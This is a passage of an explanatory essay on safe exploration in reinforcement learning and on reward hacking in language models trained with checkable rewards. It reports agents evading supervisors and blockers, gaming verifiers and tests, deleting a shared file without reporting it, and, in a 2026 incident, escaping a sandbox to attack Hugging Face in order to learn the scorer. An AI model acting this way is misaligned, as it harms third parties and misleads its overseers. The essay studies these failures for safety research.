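The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every accident, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. Suppose a short cut lets the robot deliver 10 more parcels a day, each adding 1 to the reward, with a 5% daily chance of a collision. If the penalty is 100, the short cut adds 10 − 5 = 5 a day to the reward on average, and the robot takes it. If the penalty is 300, the short cut lowers the reward by 5 on average, and the robot avoids it. The designer would have to know about the short cut in advance to choose the right penalty.

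Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. They recommend constrained reinforcement learning, which keeps harm separate from the reward. Each unsafe step adds to a cost, and the agent solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

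where E means the average over many episodes and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

A common way to train such an agent is to maximise

E[total reward] − λ(E[total cost] − d)

and adjust the penalty λ automatically. If the limit is 25 and the agent averages 75 unsafe steps, λ goes up. If the agent averages 15, λ goes down. The designer no longer has to guess the penalty, but if λ starts too low, it rises only after the agent has gone over the limit.

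A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode also allows rare disasters. An agent that takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode has the same average as one that takes none in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of more than 100 unsafe steps | 0% | 2.5% |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

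Both agents meet a limit of 25 on the average. Limiting one of the other two measures instead would rule out the erratic agent, but a rule that allows a 1% chance of disaster still permits the 150 accidents in the hospital example. Giving serious accidents more weight helps only up to a point. If a fatal accident counts as a million and the limit is 25, the limit still allows one every 40,000 episodes. The agent also has to estimate these risks from experience, so it may not learn that a rare accident is possible until one happens.

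Critics of constraints object that someone still has to write the cost function, and a designer who forgot the vase when writing the reward may forget it again. Ray and colleagues reply that a cost function can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward model can. They also expect costs to carry over between tasks more easily than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. This is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and their experiments use hand-written costs.

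### What happened in tests

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested standard algorithms on small grids, none larger than 10 by 10 squares. In one, a robot on an island had to reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it. The robot received its distance from the water at every step, so it had the information it needed to avoid the water from the start.

A2C and Rainbow (an extension of DQN) learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm had a way to treat distance from the water as a constraint, so both ignored it. The researchers expected this, and the test provides little evidence about methods designed to respect such constraints.

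Another of their grids shows how an agent can misjudge the danger of its own exploration. A flask of whisky gives a reward of 5 but makes the agent act at random 90% of the time afterwards, so it struggles to reach a gold coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule estimates the value of each position as if the agent will choose the best action from then on, which ignores the effect of the random steps. When the researchers switched to a rule that estimates value from what the agent actually does, it learned to walk around the flask.

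Safety Gym is a larger test suite of 18 simulated tasks with safety constraints. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) describes the aim as developing algorithms that are safe while they learn, so that a self-driving car, for example, could learn to avoid accidents without having any. In the tasks, a robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding things like fragile vases and moving objects. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

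The table shows Ray and colleagues' results as fractions of the results for PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs. TRPO is another standard algorithm, and CPO tries to enforce the limit at every update.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess over the limit | Unsafe steps throughout training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
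| TRPO with adjustable penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The adjustable penalty kept the agents close to the limit, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the reward. CPO earned more but stayed well over the limit, which contradicted its inventors' earlier results. The worst case was a four-legged robot, which standard algorithms taught to walk and do its tasks. With an adjustable penalty, it hardly got anywhere and its reward was close to zero, so it was safe but not useful.

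Even a robot with a perfect score could have done harm while learning. Most of the robots trained for 10 million steps, so one that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would still have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms of this kind have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### Having a person block dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch agents play slowed-down Atari games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. The game received a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over permanently, and the game ran at full speed.

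An Atari agent's mistakes do no real harm, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe. They chose moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents with oversight caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well.

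For comparison, the team trained other agents with penalties but no blocking. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though in Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the team traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops collecting examples of what happens there, and further training can then overwrite what it learned. After an agent had mastered Pong, the probability that it would choose a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped the learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action, it attempted no more catastrophic actions.

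Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird that earns points for eating seed while a coyote chases it. Agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they score more than on the unfamiliar second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of dying to repeat the level. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the screen looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose almost to the rate seen without oversight.

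The agent had found a weakness in the Blocker, much as the trained attackers found one in KataGo. Nobody had intended the agent to attack the Blocker, but its score rewarded any death the Blocker failed to prevent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to about 100 per million frames. Without oversight, the rate was 5,000 per million.

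Human time was the other difficulty. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophic action × catastrophic actions needed.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds. The untrained agent tried the forbidden action often, about once every 166 frames. An agent that had already learned to avoid it would try only about once in 100,000 frames, and a person would then need 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Training a Blocker therefore takes longer when the agent is already safer. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the ledges it could fall from, oversight would take at least a year.

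The experiments also used only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. Stepping in at the last moment can't save a car that is already sliding on ice, because the mistake was entering the bend too fast.

The tests by Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent may also learn to get round its supervisor. In one grid, the agent had to pass a square where it had a 50% chance of being stopped until the end of the episode. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow did not. In another grid, the agent lost 30 points for taking a short cut, but only when a supervisor was present, and both algorithms learned to take it when the supervisor was away. In both grids, getting round the supervisor earned more reward. A Blocker that always watches removes the chance to act unsupervised, though an agent can still search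 for actions that the Blocker fails to recognise.

Researchers now use human intervention to train real robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several versions. In HIL-SERL, a person takes control when necessary, and the robot learns from the corrections as well as from its own practice. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the person has to notice a problem but doesn't have to demonstrate a nearly perfect solution.

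These methods generally still need an operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) proposes an intervention agent that decides when to take over, what correction to make and when to return control. It learns alongside the robot's policy, and a person can still override both. This could save much of the labour that Saunders and colleagues worried about, but the intervention agent could have blind spots, as the Blocker did. The person can catch its mistakes only if they are still paying attention after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

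### Training in a simulator first

The main way to avoid this harm is to train the agent in a simulator and then use the trained policy in the real world. Mistakes during training are harmless as long as the agent can't act on anything outside the simulator. But the policy may fail if the simulator differs from the real world, a difference researchers call the reality gap.

Even a small change from the training environment can make an agent fail. Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one square. Reaching the goal earned 50 points and each step lost 1, so an agent that bumped into a wall for all 100 steps would score −100. With the bridge moved, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava. The agents had seen only one layout during training, so they could succeed there by learning a fixed route without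 learning to look for the bridge.

An agent may also come to depend on the simulator's errors, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they surfed on boxes.

One of the best documented successes comes from nuclear fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles. Engineers normally design a set of separate controllers to keep the plasma in place, and they need to do a lot more work to change its shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second, and tested it on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland.

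Learning from scratch on the machine would have been impractical, because a controller has to be fairly good already to produce useful data. The team instead trained the network on 5,000 copies of a simulator at once, usually for one to three days. They dealt with the reality gap in several ways:

| Difference between simulator and machine | What the team did |
|---|---|
| Real sensors and power supplies have delays and errors | Added delays, noise and offsets to the simulator |
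| Nobody knows the plasma's exact pressure, resistance and current profile | Chose new values at random for each run and hid them from the network |
| The simulator is inaccurate in some known conditions | Used penalties to keep the network away from them and ended runs that reached them |
| A power supply can get stuck when a coil's current changes direction | Penalised currents near zero |

The random values serve the same purpose as moving the lava bridge during training. The network can't rely on one exact value, so it has to learn control that works across the whole range. The team took the ranges from past experiments, which kept them realistic.

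In the real experiments, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed over to the network after 0.087 seconds. The network used the weights from the simulator without further training. In a basic test lasting about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in the position of its edge. The team had aimed for errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. In another experiment, the network held two separate plasmas in the machine at once for a fifth of a second.

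This is strong evidence that a policy can work on a complicated machine it has never practised on. But the physics was well understood, and the engineers knew many of the places where their simulator was wrong. They could not have penalised the network for entering conditions where they wrongly trusted the simulator. Degrave and colleagues also report small persistent errors in some quantities. They suggest that a network with a memory might remove them, but warn that it could become too closely adapted to the simulator. More training on the real machine is also possible, but any exploration would then happen there.

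A better simulator would narrow the gap. Degrave and colleagues suggested adding more of the plasma's physics. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control* (2022, later updated) reports that the code for TORAX, a plasma simulator, has been available since May 2024.

Simulating people is much harder, which also limits Silver's plan to train agents in simulation. Saunders and colleagues note that nobody can accurately simulate how a person changes strategy in response to an AI system. Ray and colleagues expect this to push developers towards training in the real world.

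## Do the lessons hold for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust how it answers, which for several years they did partly with reward models. They now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. This is much closer to how a Go program learns, because an answer is right or wrong just as a game is won or lost.

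### Learning from checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek described training a language model this way in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as an ordinary pretrained model and then learned by reinforcement learning alone. Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped this step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover.

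At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, giving its reasoning first and then a final answer. A program compared the final answer with the correct one or, for programming problems, ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received reward for being correct and for keeping to the format, but not for reasoning that made sense.

The training rule then compared each answer with the others to the same question. The advantage of answer *i* is

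Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where rᵢ is its reward. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, much as AlphaGo's second stage made the winner's moves more likely. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every answer has the right format:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
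|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success changes the model a lot, but the model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question several times and the team took the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

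The answers also got longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model began revisiting earlier steps and trying other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered performance.

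### How similar is this to AlphaGo Zero?

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | The rules of Go and random weights | Pretraining on human writing |
| Reward | The result of the game | A correct final answer or code that passes the tests, plus the right format |
| Opponent | Itself, improving as it learns | None, only a collection of questions |
| Source of better examples | Search | The best of its own 16 answers |
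| Possible actions | Legal moves | Any text up to a maximum length |

AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game has a winner, even when neither player has any skill. A language model with random weights would practically never solve a competition problem, so all 16 of its answers to a question would get zero reward and it would learn nothing. The pretrained model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. If every attempt at every question had that chance of success, at least one of 16 answers would be right 93% of the time.

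Pretraining also took most of the money. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from, so the later training was about 5% of the total. DeepSeek's results don't rule out that reinforcement learning mostly taught the model to use what it already knew more reliably, but the improvement from 15.6% to 77.9% is very large either way.

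Without an opponent, the questions don't get harder as the model improves, and no one looks for its mistakes. The model only has to satisfy the checker, which can be less exact than the rules of Go. For example, a set of tests covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for mathematics and code because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. It needed them for open-ended questions, where no program can check R1's answers, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning. An outside researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* similarly says that reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code but is less suited to matching people's tastes in writing.

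DeepMind claims a closer connection to AlphaGo for some of its systems. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. That claim is well supported, since AlphaProof adds a language model to AlphaZero's method. He also says that Deep Think, a reasoning mode of DeepMind's language model Gemini, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". This claim is much harder to assess because he doesn't say which parts of AlphaGo's approach Deep Think uses.

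### Can language models learn by self-play?

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both sets problems and solves them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the program's output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. Python runs the code to check the answer, so nobody has to write questions or solutions.

The part of the model's training that rewards good questions works as follows. The model tries each proposed problem several times, and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward for setting the problem is

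0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

The model gets a reward of 0.75 for setting a problem that it then solves in two of eight attempts, 0.25 for one it solves in six of eight, and nothing for one that is too easy or impossible. The problems should therefore get harder as the model improves, just as the opponent gets stronger in self-play.

Zhao and colleagues report that a model trained this way scored higher on average in mathematics and coding than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples, beating the best of them by 1.8 percentage points. Larger models benefited more, with gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

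The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already learned from human writing and code. That earlier training affected the results. Of two 7-billion-weight models, the one trained more on code started 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

Checking answers by running code avoids the faults of a learned judge, but it doesn't ensure that the reasoning behind them is acceptable. One of the models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced disturbing reasoning, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". A reward based only on correct answers doesn't discourage such reasoning.

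*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used actual games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker) and a simple negotiation. One model played both sides and earned +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It was then tested on mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which it had practised during self-play. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model.

| Further training | Average score on eight tests |
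|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating expert games of Kuhn poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating expert games of all three | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three | 44.5% |

Kuhn poker doesn't teach algebra, so the model must have got better at using knowledge from pretraining. The researchers found that some of its solutions to mathematics problems used habits from the games, such as working through cases one at a time and weighing outcomes by their probability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved by only 2 points.

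As with older game-playing programs, training against a fixed opponent taught the model to exploit that opponent's habits, while self-play kept improving it. The details of the learning rule also mattered a great deal. The first player usually has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues subtracted each side's average result from its reward. If the first player averages +0.3, its wins count as 0.7 and its losses as −1.3. Without separate averages for each side, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning after 200 steps.

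### Passing the check without doing the task

Like the boat in CoastRunners, a language model can earn reward without doing what its designers wanted. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks where a model has to find a general rule that explains some labelled examples. In an invented example, a model sees ten animals and has to find the rule for which ones count as mammals. If the checker tests only those ten, the model can pass by listing the mammals among them, without finding any rule. The paper also notes that models trained on programming tasks have interfered with the tests.

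*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately builds in such a fault. The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, which gives a 12-digit answer made of 1s and 2s. The checker tests only the last pair. Of the 4,096 possible answers, 1,024 end in the right pair, and only one of those is correct. All 1,024 receive the same reward, so training does not favor getting the first ten digits right. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can measure gains in reward and correctness separately, whereas developers in ordinary training often see only the reward.

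*Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, describes a similar fault that was found by accident when its automatic checker was used as the reward for training an agent. In some search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complicated code in its answers, which confused the language model that served as judge and led it to accept wrong answers. As in hide-and-seek, the problem was simple to fix once somebody had noticed it, and an extra check on the style of the answers stopped it.

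None of these cases shows how common such behaviour is. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) makes the behaviour easier to count by planting loopholes in text games. Because the researchers know where the loopholes are, a program can detect each use, and nobody has to search through records afterwards.

*CheatBench* (2026) also plants opportunities to cheat, in ten categories that include mathematical research, office work and programming. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%. Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. But *CheatBench* warns that a low score only means that a model didn't take the opportunities in the test.

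In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from another test, made up of 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it, much like the imagined robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. According to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Claude Opus 5.5 gamed the task in 4.1% of cases here, and rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

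The two figures for Opus 5.5 show how much the cheating rate depends on the test. The rate also differs widely between models, which suggests that developers can influence it. Frequent cheating therefore doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of training on checkable answers.

### When cheating makes ability hard to measure

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks and notes how long each takes a person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

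METR (2026) reported in June that it couldn't get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR defined cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. The model sometimes got hold of hidden tests or the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
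|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied on other test results and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

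OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also says readers shouldn't treat the post as formal oversight.

Some evidence about cheating comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and others in which models trained on programming tasks wrote that they intended to cheat. If developers penalise such statements during training while undetected cheating still earns reward, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it.

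METR therefore praised OpenAI for not training against this reasoning. It found the model's openly bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. So we can't tell from the low rates in Gray Swan's test alone whether the newest models behave better or have partly become better at hiding what they do.

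### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't solve.

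OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause of the incident and compares it with the boat that went in circles. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. Both accounts describe agents trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

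OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved in the incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the later tests. The evidence is a pattern over time, so it doesn't prove that training caused the incident.

Impossible tasks played a large part in the incident. No OpenAI model had previously solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An agent stuck on one rarely gave up.

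Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent got the same failing mark whether it admitted that it couldn't solve a task or the scorer caught it cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports this finding in its summary of an October article in Fortune.

Suppose a successful cheat earns a reward of 1, while a failed cheat and an admission of failure both earn 0. If 10% of attempts to cheat succeed, cheating earns 0.1 on average, which is more than admitting failure earns. A penalty of more than about 0.11 for each detected attempt would make cheating the worse choice. So would a reward of 0.2 for an honest "I can't solve this". Rewarding honesty depends less on catching every cheat, but an agent might then give up on hard tasks that it could have solved.

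The agents were not learning during these tests, so the scores could not have trained them. Earlier training with similar scoring rules may have influenced their behavior, or they may have reasoned about the scoring during the tests. OpenAI has since added graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### What human knowledge and open environments change

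Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model has read about tests, graders and reinforcement learning, and it can reason about how somebody will score its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites earlier work that found such reasoning became more common over a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The paper proposes that reinforcement learning is the main reason, because working out how a task will be graded is a good way to earn almost any reward. To test this, it compares four versions of o3 from different stages of that run, before any safety training.

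A model can also reason incorrectly about how it will be graded. According to OpenAI, many agents already had the right answer but kept working because they believed the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the extra work gained them nothing. Someone predicting these agents' behaviour from the real reward alone would have missed why they continued.

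Cheating learned by a language model may also carry over to more situations than it could in a game, where the boat's circling was useful in only one lagoon. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. Fixing one faulty reward may therefore not be enough, because the model may already have learned a more general willingness to break rules.

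But human knowledge also lets developers tell the agent what they want, which they could not do with the boat. When OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public product, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure. Some of the agents in July also refused to join the attack because they considered it wrong. Others recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway, so knowing a rule was not enough to make an agent follow it.

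Game training was harmless because the programs could take only a few kinds of action, and open environments remove that limit. AlphaGo Zero could place a stone or pass, and R1-Zero could only write an answer for a program to check. OpenAI's agents could run code. In May and June 2026, during training and before the attack, some of them gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended to give them. One of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious it was. Financiarul adds that companies now run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and use other AI models to watch them, so people may see scores rise without knowing how the agents earn them.

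Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about later systems from language models. Hassabis sees AlphaGo's methods as part of the path from Gemini to more general AI. Steven Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to resemble MuZero more than today's language models, and Silver and Sutton want agents to rely far less on human data. If AI develops that way, future agents may lack the human habits that led some of OpenAI's agents to refuse, and they may not write reasoning that people can read. Evidence that language models respond to instructions would then be a poor guide to those agents. Checkers that accept the wrong behaviour would still be a problem, because this has happened both with agents that started from random weights and with models first trained on human writing.
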